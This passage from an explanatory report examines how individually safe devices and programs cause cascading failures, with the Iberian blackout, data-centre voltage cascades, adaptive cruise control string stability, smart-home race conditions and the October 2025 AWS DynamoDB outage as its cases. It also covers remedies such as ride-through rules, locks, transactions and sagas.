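One likely reason is that R does not stay constant, because the most sensitive data centres disconnect first and those that remain tolerate more. Other equipment was also lowering the voltage. A bank of capacitors, which supply reactive power, disconnected at Ashburn in the same second as the second wave, and others followed. The formula is more useful for judging how close a grid is to a runaway chain than for predicting the exact loss.

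R is the voltage rise per megawatt lost multiplied by the number of megawatts that disconnect per unit of voltage rise. The first depends on the lines and the voltage-control equipment, and the second on the number of devices and their settings, so a test of one data centre cannot measure either.

R can also grow while every device stays the same. If the number of equally sensitive data centres in the area doubled, R would rise from 0.37 to about 0.74, and the total loss would be 3.8 times the first loss instead of 1.6 times. The hundredth data centre may therefore make a chain possible that the first could not have started, even if the two are identical and pass the same inspection.

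Spreading the thresholds would not stop this kind of chain, because each data centre that disconnects when the voltage is too high raises it further and brings the others closer to their thresholds. Likewise, in the lower half of ENTSO-E's simulation, each generator that disconnects at 49.8 Hz helps to push the frequency down to 49.7 Hz. A solar inverter that switches off at 50.2 Hz has the opposite effect, since it lowers the frequency and takes the other inverters further from their thresholds. Data centres with different thresholds would still disconnect, but one after another instead of all together, which would at least give other equipment more time to act.

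### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a cascade shut down the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by 49 specialists from grid operators and regulators, describes it as Europe's first blackout driven by high voltage. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the 472-page report.

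Between 12:03 and 12:22, the frequency and power flows on the grid oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and connecting more lines within Spain. This left the Spanish lines carrying less power, which helped push the voltage up, though it was still within its limits.

Spain also had reactors, devices that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had to switch the rest on by hand.

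The collapse took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduced their output, and smaller ones reduced theirs or disconnected | About 500 MW and 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | High-voltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
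| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnected | |

Each disconnection caused the next by raising the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose to the threshold at which the protection at other plants disconnected them. A plant that stayed connected but reduced its output also pushed the voltage up, because it absorbed less reactive power.

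Rooftop solar systems contributed less directly. When their inverters switched off because of the high voltage, the local networks drew more power from the main grid. This reduced the load on some of the main lines, which raised the voltage further.

The three recorded groups of disconnections grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW, by factors of 2.0 and 1.3. Smaller losses occurred between them, and the last two groups were only a second apart, so each group cannot be treated as the result of the previous one alone. Still, the losses kept growing, as the formula predicts when R is above 1, and both factors are far higher than the 0.37 in Virginia.

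Automatic equipment disconnected customers to save the grid, as intended. Its designers had planned for a shortage of power, in which the frequency falls and cutting demand restores the balance. Cutting demand does not lower high voltage and can raise it further, because the lines then carry less power. The generation lost before Spain and Portugal fell out of step was of the same order as the 3,000 MW that European operators plan for, so a shortage of power does not explain the collapse.

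The panel's simulations support this. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The Iberian grid would still have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe if it had had more inertia, which is the energy stored in heavy rotating generators that slows changes in frequency.

### Plants that broke the rules and rules that left a gap

The Iberian blackout is only partly a case of devices that behaved as required. The panel found that protection at some plants acted at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or acted instantly when a short delay would have let the voltage settle. Several large conventional power plants also absorbed less reactive power than they should have. An inspector could have found these faults by checking each plant separately.

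The rules allowed other weaknesses. Spanish regulations at the time required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, which made the voltage swings larger. They also allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts temporarily, although the harmonised limit elsewhere in Europe is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A plant could therefore obey every rule and still disconnect at or just above a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

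Correct settings would have lowered R, since fewer plants would have disconnected for each rise in voltage. It is less clear whether they would have brought R below 1, given how little margin the rules left. According to POWER Magazine's summary, no factor would have caused the collapse on its own, but the simulations with more reactive power suggest that some may have been necessary for it.

The panel did not assign liability, which is still in dispute. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denied any wrongdoing. The panel recommends inspecting each plant's settings. It also recommends that plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, that reactors switch on automatically, and that Spain keep to the European limit of 420 kilovolts. These measures would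 help even if every plant already obeyed the rules.

### Why data centres have sensitive settings

Owners of data centres have good reasons for disconnecting from the grid early. Savalia explains that switching to batteries costs them almost nothing, while a power failure among the computers can cost a great deal. The batteries are meant to take over at once, before anyone knows whether a voltage dip will last a twentieth of a second or an hour. Designers chose the settings for this switch when data centres were too small a part of demand for their disconnecting to matter.

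Staying connected also has drawbacks. Each disturbance reaches further into the building, and the owners would have to install recorders, share their settings with grid planners and test the equipment with the computers running. Some control software was not designed to be adjusted in this way, and some design changes would take years. Savalia concedes that some existing equipment cannot stay connected during a disturbance.

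Grid operators reply that brief dips are normal. Short circuits happen on every grid, and protective equipment usually clears them in a fraction of a second. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres in the July event were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Bernabeu compared them with the inverters of wind and solar plants, whose settings caused similar trouble. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those inverters in 2019.

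The owners' argument is sound for a single building, but it leaves out the effect on everyone else. When a data centre moves to its batteries, other grid users are exposed to the resulting surge in voltage and frequency, while its backup power would keep it running through much of the trouble. An owner who is the only one to stay connected takes on extra risk and makes almost no difference to the grid. This is a reason to set a common rule instead of appealing to each owner.

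Savalia works for a company that owns data centres but largely agrees with the grid operators. He wants the industry to stop using schemes that count voltage dips and then keep a site off the grid for hours. In return, he asks utilities to publish how often and how quickly they reconnect a faulty line, because owners cannot set their equipment to tolerate these reconnections without that information.

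The Virginia grid coped with the latest loss, but the losses in Dominion's area are growing along with the data centres. The two earlier ones, in 2024 and 2025, were about 1,500 MW each, less than half the size of the latest.

### The ride-through rules of 2026

Ride-through means staying connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. Most ride-through rules specify how far and for how long the voltage or frequency must depart from normal before a device may disconnect. They also limit how long a device may take to resume its normal consumption or production afterwards.

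Until 2026, NERC's standards did not cover data centres. On 4 May that year, it issued an alert that required grid operators and planners to respond by 3 August. Construction Owners' *NERC Issues Rare Level 3 Alert Over Data Center Load Risks* (2026) describes the alert as NERC's highest level of warning. Among other things, NERC asked planners to collect the settings that determine when data centres disconnect from the grid and reconnect.

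Texas moved from warnings to a binding rule when its utility commission approved ride-through requirements for large data centres on 9 July, effective 1 August. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) sets out the details. A data centre may reduce its consumption during a deep voltage dip, in some cases only in proportion to the drop. Once the voltage is back above 90% of normal, the data centre must return to more than 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds. The requirements for dips to between 50% and 80% of normal apply in full only after 1 January 2028.

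Federal rules will take longer. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for data centres and similar customers by 31 December. This first set covers matters such as connection requirements and the data planners need. It does not set a minimum for ride-through, but PJM expects NERC's standards to include one in 2027. A NERC working group has recommended the Texas rule as the starting point, with stricter limits where a local study shows a need.

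On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules without waiting for NERC's minimum. The version that Egan and Choi presented in September resembles the Texas rule, including its two-second limit. Dominion separately requires large new customers to show they can ride through at least six attempts to reconnect a line, each lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds. A data centre that disconnects after the third dip would fail this test. Patel (2026) reported on 2 December in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC had also submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

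These rules do much less about existing data centres. The Texas requirements exempt, among others, sites that were running or had permission to connect by 14 November 2025. The September draft from PJM (2026) would apply the rules to an existing site if the owner changed it substantially or enlarged it to 50 MW or more. Germany, by contrast, changed the settings of solar systems already on people's roofs.

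Exempting existing sites is understandable where the equipment cannot ride through a disturbance, but it means the rules mainly slow the growth of the danger. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts 26 sudden losses of demand in Texas over two years, and many of the sites that caused them are probably old enough to be exempt.

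## Controllers that are stable alone and unstable when connected

A controller repeatedly measures a quantity and adjusts something to keep that quantity near a target, as a thermostat does with room temperature, whereas a protective device usually acts once, by disconnecting something. Two controllers that each work well alone can drive each other into growing swings once they are connected.

Engineers describe such cases using stability and gain. A controller is stable if the quantity it controls settles again after a disturbance. For example, a thermostat is stable if the room returns to 20°C after somebody opens a window for a minute, and unstable if the temperature swings further and further from 20°C. A device's gain is the largest possible ratio of the size of its response to the size of the disturbance that caused it. A device with a gain of 0.9 passes on at most 90% of any disturbance,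 while one with a gain of 1.5 can enlarge a disturbance by up to 50%.

### Two controllers in a loop

Suppose two offices draw air from one duct, and each has a controller that opens a flap, called a damper, when too little air arrives. When the first damper opens further, less air reaches the second office. The second controller then opens its damper, which takes air from the first office. Each controller is stable as long as the other damper stays still.

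If both controllers have a gain of 0.9, a disturbance that opens the first damper by 10% opens the second by at most 9%, which opens the first by at most another 8.1%. Each trip round the loop multiplies the disturbance by at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the first damper opens by at most 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 53%, in total. This is the formula for a cascade of disconnections, with 0.81 in place of R.

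The small-gain theorem makes this general: two stable controllers in a loop stay stable if the product of their gains is below 1. The core of the proof is short. Let d be the size of the outside disturbance and x the size of everything that reaches the first controller, including what comes back round the loop. With gains g₁ and g₂, at most g₁·g₂·x comes back, so

x ≤ d + g₁·g₂·x, and therefore x ≤ d / (1 − g₁·g₂)

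The last step works only if g₁·g₂ is below 1.

With gains of 1.5 and 0.8, the product is 1.2 and the theorem no longer guarantees stability, even though the second controller is weaker than either controller in the first pair. The loop may still be stable, because each gain describes a worst case and the two may not occur for the same disturbance. For example, the first controller might multiply slow disturbances by 1.5 and fast ones by 0.3, while the second multiplies slow ones by 0.4 and fast ones by 0.8. One trip round the loop multiplies slow disturbances by 0.6 and fast ones by 0.24, so both die out. But if both controllers respond most strongly to slow disturbances, the dampers can open further on each trip until they reach their limits.

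### A line of cars

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead, usually by radar, and adjusts the speed to keep a set time gap, which is the time the car would need to cover that distance. In a line of such cars, each reacts only to the one in front, so there is no feedback loop between them, but a disturbance can still grow as it passes from car to car towards the back of the line.

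A line of cars is string stable if disturbances in speed do not grow from car to car. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) expresses this as a gain of at most 1 at every frequency, meaning that neither slow nor fast changes of speed are amplified. If each car amplifies a disturbance by 10%, after 20 cars it is 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as large, so a slowdown of 5 km/h at the front becomes about 34 km/h at the back. If each car reduced the disturbance by 10%, about 12% of it would remain after 20 cars.

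A car can be stable on its own and still belong to a line that is not, as a simple model in a review by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, makes clear. Each car in the model has a time gap T and an adjustment time τ, roughly the time it takes to correct most of an error in its speed. Behind a leader at constant speed, the car settles for any positive T and τ. A line of these cars is string stable only if T is at least twice τ. For an adjustment time of one second, the model gives these results for the wave that grows fastest:

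| Time gap | Growth per car | Size after 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 15% | 18 times |
| 1.5 s | 3% | 1.9 times |
| 2.0 s | None | No larger |

A tester who drives one of these cars behind a steady leader will find nothing wrong at any of the three settings. But if the leader slows down and speeds up, the tester can see the growth with a single follower. The problem is therefore easier to find than the one with the extractor fans, where testing one fan or even two reveals nothing.

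### Cruise control on real roads

Early simulations suggested that adaptive cruise control could greatly reduce congestion, but they gave the controllers favourable settings. In one that Korbmacher and colleagues cite, traffic jams almost disappeared when a fifth of the cars had adaptive cruise control. Manufacturers do not publish the settings they use.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, therefore tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving, in which a lead car changed speed in a planned pattern and a test car followed under cruise control. They then fitted this model to each car:

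acceleration = k₁·(s − η − t·v) + k₂·(speed of the car ahead − v)

Here, s is the distance to the car ahead, η the distance when both cars are stopped, t the time gap and v the car's own speed. k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly the car reacts to an error in distance and to a difference in speed. The model also includes a sensor delay of up to a second.

All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following distances, and none was close to being stable. Without the delay, a car is string stable if k₂·t + k₁·t²/2 ≥ 1. With the fitted values, the left side is between about 0.15 and 0.45, and the delay makes the condition harder to meet.

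The researchers checked this result with a line of eight cars. The leader braked from 50 to 44 mph, and seven cars of the same model followed with their cruise control set to the shortest following distance. Each braked harder than the one ahead. The last car's driver had to take over when it fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked. The slowdown had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, or by about 23% per car. The fitted model had underestimated the slowdown, predicting that the last car would slow only to a little under 34 mph.

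Those cars are now eight years old. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the car-following behavior of electric vehicles with one-pedal driving*, tested three newer electric cars, a 2024 Ford followed by two 2023 Kias of the same model, on a straight road in the US state of Georgia. They drove four speed patterns, each with two pedal settings. In all eight cases, each car's speed varied more than that of the car ahead. Between the two Kias, the variation rose by 7% to 23% in seven cases and by 76% in the eighth. Three followers on one road are a small sample, and the spread of a car's speed is a cruder measure than its gain at each frequency. Still, most of these increases are close to the 10% per car that makes a disturbance 6.7 times larger after 20 cars.

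Electric cars may still be an improvement. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten electric and ten combustion cars under cruise control, using older recordings from European tests. The electric cars typically strayed from their cruising speed by 0.39 metres per second, and the combustion cars by 0.66. The comparison covers only pairs of cars, so it does not show whether disturbances grew along a line of them.

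Some cars are not stable even alone. In November 2023, researchers at the European Commission drove three recent models about 3,000 km in Germany, and one of them never settled behind a leader at constant speed. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports that its speed rose and fell by about 0.9 metres per second every 27 seconds, and estimates that this swing raised the car's fuel use by only about 1%. The researchers then simulated lines of cars behind a leader with the same swing. Typical accelerations were 50% stronger in a line of 5 cars and 111% stronger in a line of 20. The simulation may overstate the effect, because real cars may ignore such small changes. On the road, however, the car behind the unstable one did not damp the swing either.

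### Are people any better?

Cruise control makes traffic worse only if it amplifies disturbances more than the drivers it replaces do. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*. In their experiment in Hefei, China, 25 people drove in a line and small disturbances died out. When the researchers simulated a line under cruise control, using the values fitted to the 2018 cars, six waves of slow traffic formed and grew. They attribute the difference to people's variability, particularly the extra distance people leave at higher speeds.

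The comparison is between real people and a model of old cars, because nobody has recorded a comparably long line of cars under cruise control. Other experiments suggest the opposite. In a well-known one from 2008, 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. In the Georgia test, too, variation in speed usually grew more between the first and second followers when students drove than under cruise control, though the students were new to one of the pedal settings.

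Zhou and colleagues also blame the uniformity of automated cars. This is less convincing, because a line of identical cars that each reduce a disturbance by 10% is very stable. Uniformity does harm when the shared rule amplifies disturbances, since no car in the line then compensates for the others.

### Longer gaps, faster reactions and shared data

The simplest remedy is a longer time gap, but fewer cars then fit on the road. Faster reactions also help, without reducing the number of cars that fit. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, manufacturers accept slow responses because they make the ride smoother and more comfortable. On German motorways in 2023, an automated driving system approved for traffic jams reacted in about 0.8 seconds, while the ordinary cruise control in the same car took about 2.6. At similar time gaps of 1.6 and 1.5 seconds, the automated system typically reduced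 a slowdown to 0.83 times its original size, while cruise control enlarged it to 1.31 times. The automated system worked only up to 60 km/h.

Cars can also share data by radio, which is called cooperative adaptive cruise control. A following car then receives a signal as soon as the car ahead starts braking, so it does not have to wait for the gap to shrink. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2014 test in which four cars were string unstable with ordinary cruise control and string stable with the cooperative kind. Cars can get most of the benefit without the whole line communicating, because data from just the car directly ahead already helps a great deal.

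Cars that share data can still follow each other too closely to be safe. In simulations from *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew along the line of cars at a time gap of 0.2 seconds, and string stability was assured only above about 0.4 seconds. Radio messages also arrive late, and one design that corrects for this delay works only while the clocks in all the cars agree.

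The larger obstacle is that a car gains nothing from its radio unless the car ahead has one too. *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* (2024) describes market adoption as "struggling" and examines an alternative, a production car whose radar detects both the vehicle directly ahead and the one beyond it. Reacting to both vehicles improved string stability by only about 10%, but it doubled the shortest time to impact.

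Traffic waves can be reduced without changing every car. In a 2018 experiment, one automated car among 21 on a circular track smoothed out most of the waves. Its controller kept a large gap, which let the car absorb changes in the speed of the cars ahead instead of copying them.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), regulators have adopted a string stability amendment to the United Nations regulation for driver assistance systems.

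### Stable modes and unstable switching

A car that shares data needs a second mode for when the radio link fails. Many other controllers also have several modes, and switching between stable modes can cause instability.

Consider a controller that has to keep two errors small, x and y, such as the errors in a room's temperature and humidity, each measured on a suitable scale. At each step, its two modes change the errors as follows:

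- Mode 1: new x = 0.5x + 2y, new y = 0.5y
- Mode 2: new x = 0.5x, new y = 2x + 0.5y

As matrices, these are A₁ = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and its transpose, A₂ = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors that determine whether errors shrink or grow when the same step repeats. Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so in either mode alone, every error eventually shrinks by about half per step. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, the errors develop like this:

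| Step | Mode 1 throughout (x, y) | Modes 1 and 2 in turn (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2, 0.25 | 1, 4.25 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0.13 | 9, 2.13 |
| 4 | 1, 0.06 | 4.5, 19.06 |
| 6 | 0.38, 0.02 | 20.2, 85.5 |

In mode 1, y shrinks but produces a larger x. That x also shrinks if the controller stays in mode 1, but if the controller switches to mode 2 immediately, it produces an even larger y. The product A₂·A₁, which describes one step in mode 1 followed by one in mode 2, has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so some errors grow about 4.5-fold every two steps when the controller alternates between modes.

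The switching may come from outside the controller, such as from an automation that changes a home's mode whenever somebody arrives or leaves.

One remedy is to design the modes so that they all reduce the same measure of disturbance, called a common Lyapunov function, at every step. The errors then shrink whatever the order and timing of the switches. No such function exists for these two modes, since alternating between them makes the errors grow. If the designer weakened the cross-effect in both modes from 2 to 0.5, the combined error √(x² + y²) would fall by at least 19% at every step in either mode. A designer who later adds a third mode has to check it only against this measure, not against every sequence of the other modes.

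The other remedy is to set a minimum dwell time, so that the controller stays in each mode long enough for the early growth to die away. With the original modes, four steps are slightly too few, because some errors still grow by about 0.8% with each pair of stays. Five steps are enough, because every stay of at least five steps cuts the combined error by more than a third. The advice that small power plants wait for one to five minutes of stable frequency before reconnecting has a similar purpose.

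A fixed waiting time between switches does not suit an emergency mode, because a car has to brake at once even if it changed modes a moment earlier. Designers can instead limit the average rate of switching, which allows a few switches in quick succession as long as enough time without switching follows for the errors to shrink.

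## Safe actions that do harm in the wrong order

The controller that alternated between two stable modes went wrong because of the order of its steps. Order can also matter between separate devices, when one acts on information that another has just made out of date.

*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) mentions a home whose electricity supply is too weak to run the dishwasher and the dryer together. Suppose each machine has a controller that measures the load on the supply and starts the machine only if enough power is left. Neither controller can overload the supply on its own. But if both measure the load before either machine has started, each finds enough power and starts its machine, and the two machines together overload the supply.

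This is a race condition, meaning the result depends on which program reaches a step first. Programmers call this kind "time of check to time of use" because the condition a program checked stops being true before the program acts on it.

An interleaving is one possible order for the steps of several programs, with each program's own steps kept in sequence. Two controllers with two steps each have six interleavings. In three of them the dishwasher checks first:

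| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Dishwasher checks, dishwasher starts, dryer checks, dryer waits | Safe |
| Dishwasher checks, dryer checks, dishwasher starts, dryer starts | Overload |
| Dishwasher checks, dryer checks, dryer starts, dishwasher starts | Overload |

The other three are the same with the machines swapped, so four of the six cause an overload. In practice the harmful orders happen much less often than four times in six, because a machine starts almost immediately after its check. Suppose the delay is a tenth of a second and each machine runs once an evening, at a random moment in the same hour. The two checks then fall within a tenth of a second of each other about once in 18,000 evenings, or 49 years. A company that has sold both machines to 100,000 such households should still expect five or six overloads every evening.

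### Actions that commute

Two actions commute if both orders lead to the same state. Raising a thermostat's setting by 1°C and raising it by 2°C commute, since a setting of 18°C becomes 21°C either way. Raising it by 2°C and setting it to 20°C do not commute, since the final setting is 22°C if the increase comes last and 20°C if it comes first.

A smart home routine is a list of commands carried out in sequence, and the commands from two routines can also mix. Ahsan and colleagues ran one routine that turned on all the lights and, shortly afterwards, another that turned them all off. When the two started close together, some runs ended with some lights on and others off. If one routine had finished before the other started, the lights would have ended up all on or all off.

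Two programs commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter, if neither changes anything the other reads or changes. *Transactuations* (Sengupta, Leesatapornwongsa et al., 2019) uses a test of this kind to decide which smart-home programs may send their commands at the same time. The dishwasher and dryer fail the test only if somebody lists the load on the electricity supply among the things they read and change. If the list included only devices, the two would seem to have nothing in common.

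Actions that do not commute can still be harmless, as when their order determines whether a room ends up at 20°C or 22°C and both are comfortable. Even when actions do commute, the state between them can be harmful. In the chemical reactor described earlier, opening the water and catalyst valves in either order leads to the same final state, but opening the catalyst valve first causes an accident on the way. *Knox* (Menezes, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example, a household rule that an outdoor camera may be on only while the porch light or a floodlight is on. One routine in the paper turns on the camera, locks the door and then turns on the porch light. If both lights are off when it starts, the routine briefly breaks the rule, which turning on the porch light first would prevent.

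### Why tests seldom meet the harmful order

The number of interleavings grows very quickly. For R programs with k steps each, Menezes and colleagues give it as

(R·k)! / (k!)^R

The numerator counts every arrangement of all the steps. Dividing by the denominator removes the arrangements in which any program's steps are out of sequence. Two devices with ten steps each can interleave in 20!/(10!)² = 184,756 ways, and three can interleave in 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.55 trillion. A tester trying a thousand orders a second would need about three minutes to cover two devices and about 176 years to cover three.

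Repeating an ordinary test does not cover all the possible orders, because the programs run at about the same speed each time and their steps mostly interleave in the same few ways. A race condition stopped the alarms at an Ohio power company during the North American blackout of August 2003. The Register (2004) reports that engineers searched about a million lines of code and could reproduce the failure only by adding delays to the program. They found the cause about eight weeks after the blackout.

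Newer tools control the order directly. *REINS* (2026) uses an AI agent to work out which orders look dangerous, then makes the program run in those orders. It found six previously unknown bugs of this kind in real software projects, and the developers have confirmed three of them.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a race condition disrupted much of the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing services. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the disruption began in the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend.

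Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates names into numerical addresses. An AWS program called the planner regularly produces a plan listing which machines should receive traffic and how much. Three identical workers, which AWS calls enactors, install the latest plan in the directory under each of DynamoDB's names. The workers run in separate locations, so updates continue if one location fails. Each worker checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the installed one. When it finishes, it deletes plans much older than its own.

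On the night of the outage, one worker was unusually slow. The plan numbers below are invented, but the sequence is the one AWS describes:

| Step | Slow worker | Fast worker | Installed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 | | 109 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying | Installs plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | | Begins to delete plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| 4 | Installs plan 110 | | 110 |
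| 5 | | Deletes plan 110 | None |

The slow worker's check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 4. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's main domain name in the region lost all its IP addresses.

Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained the delay in a talk, according to an automatic transcript that Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. AWS had given each name a lock, which only one worker could hold at a time, to keep workers from changing the same name at once. A worker that failed to get the lock waited and tried again. The delayed worker failed several times in a row, so the lock, a standard protection against races, contributed to its check going out of date.

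The next plan should have repaired the damage quickly. But each update also recorded the previously installed plan, so that operators could return to it, and AWS had designed the updates so that if either change failed, neither took effect. With the installed plan deleted, there was nothing valid to record, so every update failed. Many of the engineers' repair tools also relied on the workers, and people had to restore the addresses by hand. They finished at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40, almost three hours after the failure began.

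Other services took much longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, uses DynamoDB to track its physical machines. Each machine has a lease that EC2 must keep renewing, and many leases ran out during the failure. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit new requests and restart parts of the system.

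By then EC2 also had a backlog of network settings to send out, so some new servers started without a working connection. Automatic health checks treated these servers as faulty and removed healthy equipment from service, much as protective devices on a power grid can disconnect plants the grid needs. AWS says the main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14½ hours after it began. It restored the last affected clusters of Redshift, its data-analysis service, at 4:05 the next morning.

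AWS switched off the planner and workers worldwide until it had fixed the race condition. According to Howard, the fix was in place in every region by 28 October. AWS also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, to test EC2's recovery process, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long.

### Was each worker safe?

Each worker was safe on its own, because a single worker running alone would have installed the plans in order and deleted only unused ones. AWS ran three to protect against a breakdown, and the race could occur only because there was more than one.

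Two models of the outage, both simplified from AWS's public account, support this. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) used a program that tries every order of steps. With two workers, it found an order in which the faster one deletes plan 3 just after the slower one has installed it. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) shows that the failure can occur when each worker takes a plan, installs it and cleans up in three separate steps, but not when it does all three as one uninterrupted action.

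The workers could arguably be called defective, because they shared a program that AWS could correct. Howard said the original design was correct but the code had drifted from it in small details over the years. The extractor fans have no such fix, because nothing is wrong with any one fan's design.

Both descriptions are accurate, but a test of one worker could not have found the defect. Howard says the unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, all passed, and that engineers could have run one a million times without triggering the harmful sequence. A reviewer reading the code might have found it, but only by asking what a second worker could do between any two lines. The designers had allowed for a worker installing a slightly old plan, which the next update would correct, and they deleted very old plans because nobody should need them. They had not considered that a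 worker might install a plan old enough to delete.

### Locks, version checks and all-or-nothing actions

*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes that a remedy for classic races has to keep a successful check true until the program has acted on it. A lock does this if the program holds it from the check through the action. AWS's workers took a separate lock for each name only after the check, so the locks prevented simultaneous changes to a name but not a late change based on an outdated check.

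Ahsan and colleagues describe a case where a lock works well. Every Monday at 11 p.m., a routine opens the garage, sends a robotic rubbish bin out to the drive and closes the garage. A resident going to bed at that time starts another routine that ends by closing the garage, and the door may hit the bin. If the first routine holds a lock on the door, the second has to wait.

In a simulated morning with four residents and 29 routines, letting only one routine run at a time made the typical routine take 16 times as long as under a scheme that locks individual devices and lets routines lend one another the devices they are not using. The device-locking scheme was about as fast as having no locks in the simulated home and 23% slower in a simulated factory. But it would let the dishwasher and dryer run together, because they are separate devices, so Ahsan and colleagues recommend running one routine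 at a time in a home with a weak power supply. A designer who noticed that the machines share the supply could instead add a lock for it.

A version check avoids most of the waiting. The program records the version of the data it reads, and the database accepts its change only if that version is still current. If not, the program starts again. This works well when conflicts are rare, but frequent conflicts waste a lot of work. The check and the change must also be a single step, or another program can act between them. In the AWS outage, having the fast worker check whether plan 110 was in use before deleting it would not have been a safe fix, because the slow worker could have installed the plan between the check and the deletion.

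AI agents may think for a while between reading data and acting on it, which leaves more time than in ordinary programs for the data to change. *Atomix* (2026) points out that locking each tool call does not cover that gap, so agents working on the same booking can overwrite one another's changes by acting on outdated plans. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a test of 66 tasks for this weakness. Their three countermeasures, one of which merges the check and the action into a single tool, together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

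All-or-nothing actions, which database engineers call transactions, prevent harm from a sequence that stops halfway. If a step fails, the database restores the old values. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) lists this property along with two others, that the results survive failures and that the change is correct. Long transactions can slow everything else down, and undoing one may force the database to undo others that relied on it. Transactions can also block repairs, as in the AWS outage, when one impossible part of an all-or-nothing update blocked the part that would have repaired the system.

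### Actions that nobody can undo

These remedies work poorly for physical devices. Sengupta and colleagues note that software can neither lock a device nor reliably return it to its earlier state. A software lock restrains only the programs that request it, so a resident can still close the garage by hand. Devices are also slow to respond. The door lock that Sengupta and colleagues tested took 3.6 seconds on average and almost 10 at worst, and until it responds, a program cannot determine whether the door is locked.

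Undoing an action is harder still. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, Jim Gray gave drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile as examples of actions that people can only compensate for afterwards. Ahsan and colleagues' system can turn off a sprinkler when a routine fails, but it cannot recover the water already released.

One approach, called a saga, divides a long task into smaller transactions, each with an action that compensates for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies sagas to AI agents. In an example from *Atomix*, an agent booking a trip can release a reserved flight for free and cancel a hotel for a fee, but cannot recall a confirmation email. *Atomix* therefore holds back irreversible effects until the rest of the task can safely be made final.

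Sengupta and colleagues do something similar for homes. Their system works out a program's results in software, checks for conflicts with other programs, and only then sends commands to the devices. If too few devices respond, it corrects its own records instead of trying to reverse what the devices have done. Without this correction, an alarm command lost to radio interference could leave the alarm silent but recorded as on, and the program would not try again when it next detected a burglar. Across ten applications, the system made programs take about 1.5 times as long on average when nothing failed.

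A system must undo even reversible actions in the right order. If a computer has safely opened the reactor's water valve and then its catalyst valve, it must close the catalyst valve first. Closing the water valve first would cause the accident that the opening order avoided.

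## Small effects that add up over time

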